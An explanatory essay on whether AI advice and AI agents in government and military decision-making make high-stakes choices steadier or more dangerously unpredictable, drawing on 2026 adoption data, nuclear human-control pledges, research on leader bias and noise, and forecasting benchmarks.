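# Does AI-Assisted Governance Make High-Stakes Decisions More or Less Dangerously Unpredictable?

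## What the dispute is about

AI-assisted governance is the use of AI systems to inform, check or carry out decisions at the top of governments and other powerful organisations. Many of these systems are large language models, which learn from text and respond in text. Civil servants in several countries use them to condense documents and draft replies, and military staffs use AI in planning and intelligence work. People disagree about how AI will affect high-stakes decisions on war, crises and economic policy. Some expect it to make these decisions steadier, while others expect it to create a new instability that nobody can follow or stop.

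Both expectations appear in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, a post that the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen published in 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Gooen wants organisations to use AI to reach standards that no purely human institution meets, such as 99.99% reliability in avoiding lies and corruption. One objection he raises to his own proposal is that capable AI agents, systems that act by themselves towards a goal, might interact strategically in ways that produce "dynamics far beyond human understanding, leading to a loss of control". Loss of control means that people can no longer understand, correct or stop what AI systems do on their behalf.

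Gooen takes the objection seriously but disagrees with it. He suspects that careful AI assistance is "more likely to ultimately reduce destructive unpredictability than increase it", because individual leaders with unchecked biases now make many high-stakes decisions, and well-designed systems would be more consistent and transparent.

Gooen limits his claim to "thoughtful" assistance and "well-designed" systems. He assumes heavy investment in interpretability (research into how an AI system arrives at its output) and accepts that AI assistance will add some complexity. He offers no measurements and describes the post as the product of rough ideation. The objection is also conditional, because it concerns highly capable agents that deal with one another strategically. A single example, such as a bad chatbot answer offered against Gooen or a reckless president offered against his critics,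 therefore refutes neither side. Testing the claim requires specifying how much authority the AI system has and what "unpredictability" means.

### How much a government hands over

In the most modest uses, an AI system summarises or forecasts and a person does the rest. A US Army team built an agent that cut a reporting process for the White House's football World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Forecasts can also inform much higher-level decisions. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million US Air Force contract for a strategic decision-making platform. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and about 25,000 (78%) were accurate, though that figure means little without knowing how hard the predictions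 were. Rhombus officials say their system helped calm a flare-up between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations.

A system that recommends options goes further, because it narrows what the decision-maker considers. Japan's Digital Agency is testing an application that drafts several possible answers to a parliamentary question, based on earlier government replies and debates. According to UA.News' *Japan tests AI app for officials’ parliamentary responses*, which cites The Japan Times, officials can choose a "political judgment mode" that takes political considerations into account. The officials edit the drafts and give final approval. Summaries, forecasts and recommendations are all decision support, because the AI supplies material and a person decides.

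Gooen especially favours using AI to monitor leaders. Heavily restricted systems with no executive powers would read officials' communications and flag possible misconduct. He also suggests requiring both human and AI authorisation for sensitive actions. This would give the AI much more authority than it sounds, because it could veto any of those actions by withholding approval.

Governments also use AI agents to carry out tasks. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a study by the German and Swiss advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, cites Albania, which has given the title of "AI minister" to Diella, a system for handling public procurement. US Army Cyber Command is building a workforce of agents to run, defend and attack networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that for each task his staff ask whether the agent may do it alone or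 a person should check. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), he adds that a person remains in the loop for all of the work, and that the command gives agents more freedom as they prove reliable.

The two sides often have different points on this scale in mind. When a reader replied to Gooen's post with a warning about the risks of replacing long-established structures with AI, Gooen answered that he meant "augmenting", with executives taking advice from AI systems and auditors using AI to check on the executives. He said he did not want to replace top executives with AIs any time soon. Critics often start from the far end of the scale, where AI itself governs. *A Framework for Governance Under Radical Capability Asymmetry* (Rost, 2026) sets out six conditions for acceptable rule, including legitimacy and accountability, and finds that a superintelligent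 system with bounded governing authority has structural failures on four of them. This is a serious result about AI rulers, but it has little bearing on a prime minister who asks an AI for a second opinion.

Optimists also disagree with each other. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has published an argument that consequential decisions should be handed to AIs because they will come to make much better ones than people do. Someone can accept Gooen's case for AI advice and entirely reject Forethought's argument.

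The degrees do blend into one another, though, which is the critics' best reply to the charge that they are attacking something nobody proposes. Eubank's command routinely moves tasks from checked to unchecked. The Marine Corps is testing a network of agents to help battalions and smaller units that have lost contact with command and must decide fast, according to Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of a US audit. Such a unit has little time to question the agents' recommendations and cannot consult headquarters.

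### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and others pressed President John F. Kennedy to bomb them. He chose a naval blockade and back-channel diplomacy instead, as The New Republic recounts, and the crisis ended without an American attack. People could call that decision unpredictable in at least four senses, and AI might make such decisions more predictable in one sense but less predictable in another.

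Scatter, or noise, is unwanted spread between judgements of the same case. If a hundred presidents had the same photographs and the same advisers, or one president had them on a hundred different mornings, some decisions would be to bomb and others not to. Bias is error that leans the same way each time. A president who always believes the most alarming estimate is badly biased but entirely consistent. For an AI model, the matching measure is run-to-run agreement, which is how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question again.

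Legibility is how well outsiders can understand why a decision was made and predict the next one. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet leaders could not watch Kennedy's advisers argue, so they had to guess what he would do and why. Legibility can be low even when decisions are consistent. Kennedy could have baffled Moscow even if he would have ordered the blockade every time he faced the same situation.

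Consistency can hide rare extreme choices. Suppose one president orders a blockade 99 times in 100 and a nuclear strike once. If he is given the same file twice, his answers match about 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802). Another president tosses a coin between a blockade and a formal protest, so her answers match only half the time. He is far more dangerous than she is, even though his answers are far more consistent. Over fifty independent crises of this kind, he has a roughly 40% chance of ordering at least one strike (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

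**Surprises from interaction.** Two predictable rules can together produce escalation, a rise in the intensity of a conflict, that testing either rule alone would not reveal. Suppose Washington and Moscow each follow a published rule of going one level above the other side whenever it raises its alert level. Both start at level one of five. A faulty radar reading sends Washington to two, Moscow answers with three, Washington goes to four and Moscow to five. Each rule always gives the same response to the same move, but a test of either one against an opponent that stays put would show only a single modest step.

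Gooen's reply is mainly about scatter and hidden reasons. He expects AI to make decisions more consistent and more legible. The objection he is answering is about how governments interact. Both could be right, because each government could decide more consistently and explain itself better while the interactions between them became harder to predict. Evidence that a model gives consistent answers would then support Gooen on scatter without weakening the objection.

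The word "destructive" matters in his sentence because some unpredictability does no harm. Destructive unpredictability is variation or surprise in high-stakes decisions that raises the chance of severe harm. The coin-tossing president is unpredictable, but only between two fairly safe options. Kennedy's choice surprised anyone who knew only his generals' advice, and on most accounts it was a good one, whereas a president certain to bomb would have been perfectly predictable. Leaders who change course when the facts change are harder to forecast than leaders who don't, and governments sometimes keep an adversary guessing to deter it.

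### Where governments stood in late 2026

The largest visible adoption is in the US military. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for generative AI, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). On 31 August the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). User counts measure access, not whether anything a chatbot wrote reached a commander.

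Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two analysts of military AI, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon's AI effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said it had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the US military used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets, which greatly shortened the time targeting took.

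Oversight has grown more slowly. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. GAO examined a selection of these uses, including AI agents, and noted that the department's January 2026 strategy puts speed first. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office in charge of responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February.

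Civilian ministries mostly still use AI for modest tasks. Ireland's public service uses it mainly to draft, summarise and process documents, according to a November 2026 paper for ministers reported in The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026). Hosford's *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (2026) found in August that Irish departments forbid staff to use AI to generate answers to members of parliament or the press. Japan is now testing AI for that task. According to UA.News' *Japan adds AI agent to platform for 180,000 civil servants*, Japan has also added an agent function to Gennai, a platform open to about 180,000 civil servants; from a single instruction, the agent can prepare the minutes of a meeting, summarise them and send them round.

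Official descriptions of AI use can leave out the most important use. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day structuring his thoughts with AI chatbots, asking for two or three more ideas and repeating this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom-of-information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Both statements may be true if "function" is read narrowly, but outsiders still learn almost nothing about how the chatbots' advice influenced his decisions. The British government did release seven of a technology secretary's ChatGPT prompts, which were fairly simple, but then rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

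The US tariffs of April 2025 raise the same difficulty at a much higher level. Several observers worked backwards from the published rates to a formula, and found that multiple chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch treats the episode as an "admittedly unprovable" example of chatbot influence, and no one has established more than a resemblance. The chatbots' answers included warnings that the formula was extremely simplistic. Officials in a hurry can arrive at a very simple formula unaided, and language models can repeat one that was already in circulation. Outsiders quickly worked out the formula but still could not tell where it came from.

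Nuclear weapons are the one field in which governments have publicly set a limit on AI. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements in favour of human control from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, though their commitments differ. It lists no statements from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Statement | What stays with people |
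|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022; joint paper with the US and France, August 2022 | Political control of the weapons; all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on their use |
| France | The same joint paper, noted again before the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same critical actions |
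| China | Joint affirmation with the US, November 2024; white paper, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons; ultimate responsibility |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | Support for the principle of meaningful human control over decisions on use |

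India repeated its position at the United Nations on 19 October 2026 (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). Its delegate, Manish Tewari, conceded that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" (The Tribune, *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons asked all nuclear-armed states to guarantee human control. All nine of those states had boycotted the conference, according to the Associated Press (WPXI, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*).

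Sources also disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp say that this work is "taking a back seat" for the Pentagon, though some of it continues, such as cybersecurity for the command network. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* describes nuclear-armed states as "rapidly integrating" AI. The first claim covers only the Pentagon, while the second covers all nuclear-armed states, and little of the underlying evidence is public.

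The pledges are firmest against an AI agent that launches a weapon and much weaker on AI that gives advice. The 2024 wording agreed by the United States and China covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. If a machine had told Kennedy that the missiles in Cuba would be ready by morning, that decision would still formally have been his. The American, British and French wording also covers the actions that inform a decision, but the human in the loop may simply be a person who reads the machine's assessment and passes it on. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) points out that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know when an assessment comes from AI, be able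 to challenge its assumptions and its confidence, and have the authority and the time to disregard it. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states are not actively discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice.

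## The case that AI support would steady decisions leaders now distort

Gooen's expectation that AI will steady high-stakes decisions depends on four claims, and accepting one of them does not commit anyone to the next.

1. A small number of people make the decisions that matter most.
2. Their judgement leans in particular directions and also scatters, so the same facts can lead to different decisions depending on who holds office and on what day.
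3. Engineers can test an AI adviser on thousands of cases before anyone relies on it, give every office the same version, and log whatever it writes. Nobody can do this with a president.
4. Leaders who use such advice would therefore treat like cases more alike, and outsiders who knew the advice would find the decisions easier to foresee.

Economists and psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence on how much leaders matter and the mistakes they make. There is less evidence that an AI adviser would do better, and most of it comes from tasks that are nothing like a nuclear crisis.

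### How much depends on who is in charge

Gooen argues in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* that improving the reasoning of a few leaders may be the best-targeted way to influence the long-run future. That holds only if individual leaders change what their countries do, which is hard to show. Voters and plotters tend to remove leaders when things go badly, so a recovery under a new leader may have other causes.

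Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with growth in the five years after. If leaders made no difference, these changes in growth would vary no more than changes at other times in the same country. Their variance was about 31% higher. Jones and Olken calculated from this that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. This estimate assumes that each leader's quality is independent of their predecessor's, and it falls to about one point if successors are always their predecessors' opposites. When they repeated the test with the deaths dated five or six years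 earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the changes of leader caused it.

The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. China's growth rose from 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% afterwards, but falls elsewhere offset such gains. The deaths are therefore mostly evidence of variation between leaders, with a country's growth depending partly on who happened to hold office.

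The effect came from autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised growth by 2.1 points. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies, and among autocracies they found the strongest effects where no party or legislature constrained the leader. Other economists dispute the contrast. Berry and Fowler (2021) report in *Leadership or luck?* that William Easterly and Steven Pennings estimated a separate growth effect for every leader and found at least as much variation between leaders in democracies as in autocracies.

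Berry and Fowler also question the use of leaders' deaths, because a sudden death can disrupt a government whoever takes over, and the 2005 design could count that disruption as a difference in ability. Their alternative uses every change of leader. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served, keeping each leader's length of tenure, and found that the true order fitted the growth record better than the shuffled ones did, more so in autocracies. The same test produced little evidence that chief executives affect their companies' performance and none that American mayors affect their cities' economies, so it doesn't show leaders to be important in every setting.

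War is harder to study this way. Jones and Olken saw no unusual change in wars after natural deaths, but wars are so rare that 57 cases could easily fail to reveal an effect. Their second study, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007), used assassination attempts instead. They collected 298 attempts on national leaders since 1875, 59 of them successful, and compared successes with failures among the attempts in which the weapon went off. The comparison works because luck often decides whether an attempt succeeds. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train, because bad weather had grounded his flight. A bomb that would probably have killed him went off 13 minutes later. Compared with a failed attempt, killing an autocrat made a move towards democracy 13 percentage points more likely. It also intensified small conflicts already under way, and weaker evidence suggests it ended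 large wars sooner.

These studies establish that leaders differ, which is less than Gooen needs. Mao and Deng Xiaoping differed in what they wanted as well as in how accurately they judged things. A better adviser can correct a leader's estimate of next year's harvest, but it will not make two leaders with different aims choose the same policy. The leaders with most influence are also those whom institutions constrain least, and nothing obliges them to install an adviser that contradicts them. (Carl Shulman, whose case for AI advisers comes up below, worries that such regimes would tune their AI to feed their delusions.)

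Advisers seem to matter, and an AI system would usually enter government as one. Kertzer (2022) describes a dataset of 2,881 foreign-policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. He and his co-authors estimated how hawkish each of 1,073 decision-makers was, and they argue that advisers' attitudes to force shape what the state does even though the president has the last word. If that is right, a well-calibrated AI adviser could steady a government without making the final decisions, but a hawkish one could also push it towards war.

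### Errors that favour hawks

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, gathered historical cases of misjudgement in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Leaders fitted new evidence to what they already believed. They also tended to see an adversary as more unified and more deliberate than it was, so a local commander's blunder looked like part of a plan.

Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, went further and claimed that nearly all the known biases favor hawkish decisions. They wrote that a leader advised by both a hawk and a dove will find the hawk more persuasive than the hawk deserves. They discuss seven biases, starting with overconfidence. In one survey, 94% of university professors rated themselves better teachers than their institution's average. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more when the real figure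 was about a third. In war, overconfidence can lead both sides to expect to win. If each puts its chances at 70%, their estimates add up to 140%, and a settlement that reflects the true odds will look like a bad deal to both.

People also explain an opponent's behaviour by character when circumstances would explain it better. In a classic experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. They largely took the essays at face value, even when told that the writers had no choice of side. Rivals make this error selectively. In interviews, political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria attributed an enemy's hostile acts to its nature and its friendly acts to pressure. Extra time to think may not help. In one computer game, players who spent several minutes imagining their partners' motives became more suspicious of them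 and more confident in their mistakes.

The remaining biases mostly concern bargaining. Leaders assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they don't notice that they look threatening. They feel what they concede more keenly than what they get in return, and they undervalue any offer because a rival made it. They also gamble to avoid a sure loss and treat a possible future war as certain.

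Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that most of the experiments had nothing to do with international conflict, and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. Suspicion is also sometimes correct, as it was with Hitler in the 1930s. In the wargame closest to their subject, players who launched unprovoked attacks were especially overconfident, but the effect was statistically significant only among men. Their list of biases is best read as a set of predictions about the direction in which leaders will err, which historians still have to check case by case.

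An obvious remedy that needs no AI is to involve more people in the decision. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three large group experiments. Groups showed these hawkish biases about as strongly as individuals did, whether one member was in charge or all were equal, and diverse groups did no better. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that groups may be just as likely as individuals to push foreign policy in a hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?*, 2022). This supports Gooen's argument that no reform without AI looks likely to improve governments much within 20 years, but it does not show that AI will improve them.

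Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of hawkish writing, so they may be hawkish too. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technologists worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI inputs. The AI sometimes exposed a hidden assumption or widened the range of options, and at other times it reinforced overconfidence. The workshop was designed to provoke discussion and did not measure how often each happened.

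### What scatter costs

Most of this research concerns bias. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argued in *Noise* (2021) that organisations pay too little attention to scatter, because nobody sees it without looking for it. They measure it with a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same cases separately and their answers are compared. At an insurance company, executives guessed that two underwriters pricing the same risk would differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55%, so one might quote $9,500 where another quoted $16,700.

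The book also reanalyses an older study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The judges all agreed on whether to send the defendant to prison in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random differed by an average of more than three and a half years on the same defendant. Some of the spread came from judges who were harsher overall. Just as much came from judges who were harsh on some kinds of case and lenient on others, a pattern that ranking judges by severity would miss.

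No one has run such an audit on heads of government. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein think the lesson still applies, because even a one-off decision is one draw from many possible decisions. That seems right in principle, but we don't know how much judgments vary from one president to another.

Statisticians often score judgements by their mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between judgement and truth. It splits exactly into two parts:

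**mean squared error = bias² + noise²**

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose an adversary has 20 missiles ready to fire. A leader who looked at the evidence on many different days would estimate 23 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Her bias is 3 and her noise is 4, so her mean squared error, which is bias squared plus noise squared, is 9 + 16 = 25. An AI adviser that averages 24 with a standard deviation of 1 has a larger bias but a lower mean squared error, 16 + 1 = 17. A second adviser with the same noise averages 26, and its mean squared error is 36 + 1 = 37. An adviser with noise of 1 has a lower mean squared error than this leader only if its bias is below about 4.9.

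For Gooen's proposal, the more relevant score may be that of leader and adviser together. If she simply averages her estimate with the adviser's, and their scatter is independent, the figures come out like this:

| Whose estimate | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| Adviser with bias 4, alone | 4 | 1 | 17 |
| Adviser with bias 6, alone | 6 | 1 | 37 |
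| Leader averaged with the adviser of bias 4 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 16.5 |
| Leader averaged with the adviser of bias 6 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 24.5 |

Even the bad adviser helps very slightly, because averaging halves the leader's scatter. If it underestimated by 6 instead, while she still overestimated by 3, the average would score 6.5. This is about the best argument for advising leaders rather than replacing them. It assumes that she gives the adviser half the weight, which real leaders may not do.

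Auditors can measure noise without knowing the right answer, because they only compare answers with each other. To measure bias, they need the right answer, which in a crisis may not be known for years, if ever. The advisers with biases of 4 and 6 would score the same on a consistency test, so a government that ran only that test might choose the one that makes its decisions worse.

Squared error is also a poor guide to some decisions because it penalizes overestimating an attack by five missiles exactly as much as underestimating it by five. A false warning of attack and a missed attack are both terrible, but in different ways, and no officer on duty would treat them as equivalent.

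### Rules against experts

Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared the accuracy of simple statistical rules and expert judgement on cases with known outcomes. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 of these comparisons in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), on questions such as who would commit another crime or how a patient would respond to treatment. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and clearly less accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Even when a rule is only as accurate as an expert, it is cheaper and easier to check, and it gives the same answer every time.

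For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock scored more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 specialists on politics and economics. Crude rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue, did better than the specialists.

Decisions about nuclear war differ from all this in at least two ways. First, parole boards see thousands of prisoners, but no state has ever fired a nuclear weapon at another state that could fire back, so there are no past cases from which to build a rule. Second, an adversary can adapt to the rule, which a tumour can't do. A general who knows how the other side's system reads troop movements can arrange his troops to get the reading he wants. Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began this line of research, gave the example of a formula which predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and which you should overrule if you have just learned that he broke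 his leg. Crises are full of facts like this, which matter enormously and which no earlier case contained.

The results therefore carry over best to the estimates that feed a decision, such as whether a ceasefire will last the month or how quickly a country could mobilise, because these have past cases to draw on. They carry over much less well to the decision to strike. Language models also lack the built-in consistency of the formulas that Grove and colleagues studied, and can answer the same question differently on a second try.

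### Can AI systems forecast?

Unlike a fixed formula, a language model can take the broken leg into account if someone mentions it, so forecasting tournaments offer a fairer test. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Scores on a shared set of questions let people compare forecasters fairly, which a bare success rate, such as the 78% that Rhombus Power reported, does not.

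The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions whose answers are unknown when entrants submit their forecasts, so a model cannot have read about the outcome. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best language model scored 0.101. Models already outperformed the general public and were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued in a straight line, they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with the institute's margin of error running from December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer of 2025, a system built by Mantic, a British start-up, came eighth among several hundred entrants in a public contest on the forecasting site Metaculus.

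These results support the claim that AI can give useful advice about the near future, and they are much more relevant than anything available when Gooen wrote. Some ForecastBench questions concern counts of armed clashes in particular countries. But tournament questions have to resolve within weeks or months, and many concern quantities with long records. Nobody can score a forecast of what Beijing would have done if Washington had blockaded a port, because Washington did not blockade it. Leaders mostly need conditional forecasts like this, and they might trust an AI adviser's answers because it did well on tournament questions, even though nobody can grade those answers.

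### Advice that is costly to ignore

Leaders can also disregard excellent advice. *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, an 80,000 Hours interview (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), describes how AI might change that. Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues that experts now disagree about most political questions, so almost nobody can show that a politician acted irresponsibly. Similarly, a reporter who invents an interview loses her job, but one who quotes selectively usually keeps his because there is no agreed test for selective quotation. If AI advisers built up a record so good that everyone, including the opposition, accepted it, and anyone could look up their advice, a minister who ignored that advice and failed would look much worse than she would today. If she had followed it, she could cite it in her defence.

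Shulman's main example is COVID-19, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. At that figure, a 1% annual chance of such a pandemic has an expected cost of $100 billion a year, so spending about that much on prevention would pay for itself. He then considers how AI advice could have changed governments' responses. Local officials in Wuhan had reason to play down the first cases because bad news could end their careers. If an honest AI adviser had been on record telling them to report the outbreak, reporting it would have been the safe choice. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control blocked other laboratories' tests while botching its own. An AI adviser the president trusted could have told him this and explained how the delay would affect his chances of re-election. Shulman also thinks the US vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, deserved at least ten times the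 money. Officials held back partly because they feared being blamed if the vaccines they paid for failed, and public AI advice would have shielded them from that blame.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable without experiments that nobody can run. He added that people often distrust sources with good records, and that an opposition party may want the government to fail. Shulman replied that some people already forecast political events better than others do, so there is something to know. He also said that advisers don't need to persuade everyone. Top leaders could use systems that their own allies had built or audited, and if even 5% of voters judged governments by such advice, they could swing elections.

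Hindsight weakens the COVID-19 story, because the imagined adviser is right at every step only because Shulman already knows what happened. He also relies on two kinds of adviser with different effects. When voters can consult an adviser, leaders face a penalty for ignoring it, and governments become more predictable because anyone who reads the advice can guess the decision. An adviser that a leader's allies build in private has neither effect. A government could publish the advice in a pandemic or a budget crisis, but doing so in a military confrontation would reveal its thinking to the enemy, so Shulman's mechanism is weakest in the most dangerous situations.

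Fear of blame also makes officials follow advice whether or not it is right. Wuhan's officials would have been equally protected from blame if the adviser had mistakenly told them to wait. In the formula's terms, this deference reduces noise but passes any bias the adviser has on to the final decision.

### Standards and tools

*A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* also makes a more ordinary argument, from standardisation. Units of measurement, building codes and some economic policies made essential systems more reliable, and Gooen expects AI to do the same for government by helping leaders converge on policies backed by good evidence. Building codes are the most useful comparison. Engineers wrote them after seeing which buildings fell down and keep revising them, but governments have far fewer failures to learn from. Economic policy also shows the risk of convergence, since most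 large economies followed the same rule, the gold standard, into the Great Depression, and the countries that abandoned it early generally recovered sooner.

On oversight, Gooen asks how a team of 20 people could meet his 99.99% standard of integrity. If each member acts independently, each would have to be honest 99.9995% of the time, which human supervision is unlikely to achieve, however intensive. People also resent round-the-clock surveillance, whereas engineers can design an AI system from the start to be monitored constantly. And people and AI systems fail in different ways, so few tricks would work on both. If a briber could corrupt the official one time in a hundred and fool the machine one time in a hundred, and the two failures were independent, both safeguards would fail together one time in 10,000, which meets Gooen's standard. Without that independence, the benefit shrinks.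 If the official approved whatever the machine approved, the system would be only 99% reliable.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists AI forecasting and fact-checking, automated negotiation, and systems that verify treaties, such as an AI arms inspector that both sides could trust not to leak secrets. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* sketches a service that would answer any question about the future as well as a superforecaster, and another that would produce scenarios on demand. A reader with experience in scenario planning objected that much of the benefit comes from officials thinking about the future together. If a computer gives them a few finished scenarios, they may lose that skill and overlook possibilities the computer left out.

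The treaty tools address a problem that even perfectly rational leaders would face. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that states often fight because they cannot share information honestly or make promises that the other side can believe. On Fearon's account, some wars would still happen even if an adviser corrected every bias on Kahneman and Renshon's list, and a trustworthy inspector might prevent a few of them. Unlike private advice, the inspector would also make governments easier for outsiders to understand.

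Neither organisation considers the tools inherently safe. Forethought warns that they could help a small clique take and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats. 80,000 Hours expects better understanding to help on balance, because it thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding rather than malice. It recommends that only perhaps a few hundred people work on the problem for now, because it considers the field immature.

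### Two officers who broke the pattern

Opponents of steady, standardised decisions can cite two famous cases. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the heat was close to unbearable. Vadim Orlov, a signals-intelligence officer on board, later recalled that Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, helped talk him out of it, and B-59 surfaced. Other veterans have questioned how close Savitsky came to firing.

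The second case was a machine's error. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight on high clouds.

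Defenders of AI support reply that both rescues depended on who was there. Arkhipov could have sailed on any of the brigade's four submarines. If he had been on another one, Savitsky would, on the usual account, have needed only one other officer's agreement to fire. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that a colleague would have passed the warning on. Such differences between officers are a form of noise, and the risk they create grows with each false alarm. If one duty officer in five would report such an alarm as an attack, the chance that at least one of ten false alarms would be reported that way is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

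The reply is a strong criticism of the Soviet arrangements but a weaker argument for putting an AI in them. An AI adviser running on every shift would have given much the same answer each time, so the outcome would have depended on whether that answer was right. Petrov's reasons were ordinary, and a designer could have built them in as checks: counting the missiles, checking the radar and discounting a new sensor. But designers who had foreseen that sunlight on clouds could set off a false alarm would have fixed the satellites. Shulman's mechanism would also have worked against Petrov. If everyone had known the warning system to be highly reliable, overruling it would have looked reckless, and he would have had more to fear from being wrong.

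Both cases fit Gooen's proposal for double authorisation better than they fit the simple claims made by either side. Savitsky could not fire on his own authority, and the need to consult gave Arkhipov a chance to object. A second check of that kind, human or artificial, protects against one person's lapse in judgment. In Petrov's case, the warning system had already reported an attack, which was in effect the first approval, so only the human check remained.

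## The case that AI agents would create dynamics no one can follow

Some critics of AI support argue that AI systems reacting to one another can behave in ways nobody designed, and faster than people can intervene, even if each system is accurate, consistent and obedient to its owner. The arguments for AI support mostly concern a single government and its adviser, rather than several systems interacting.

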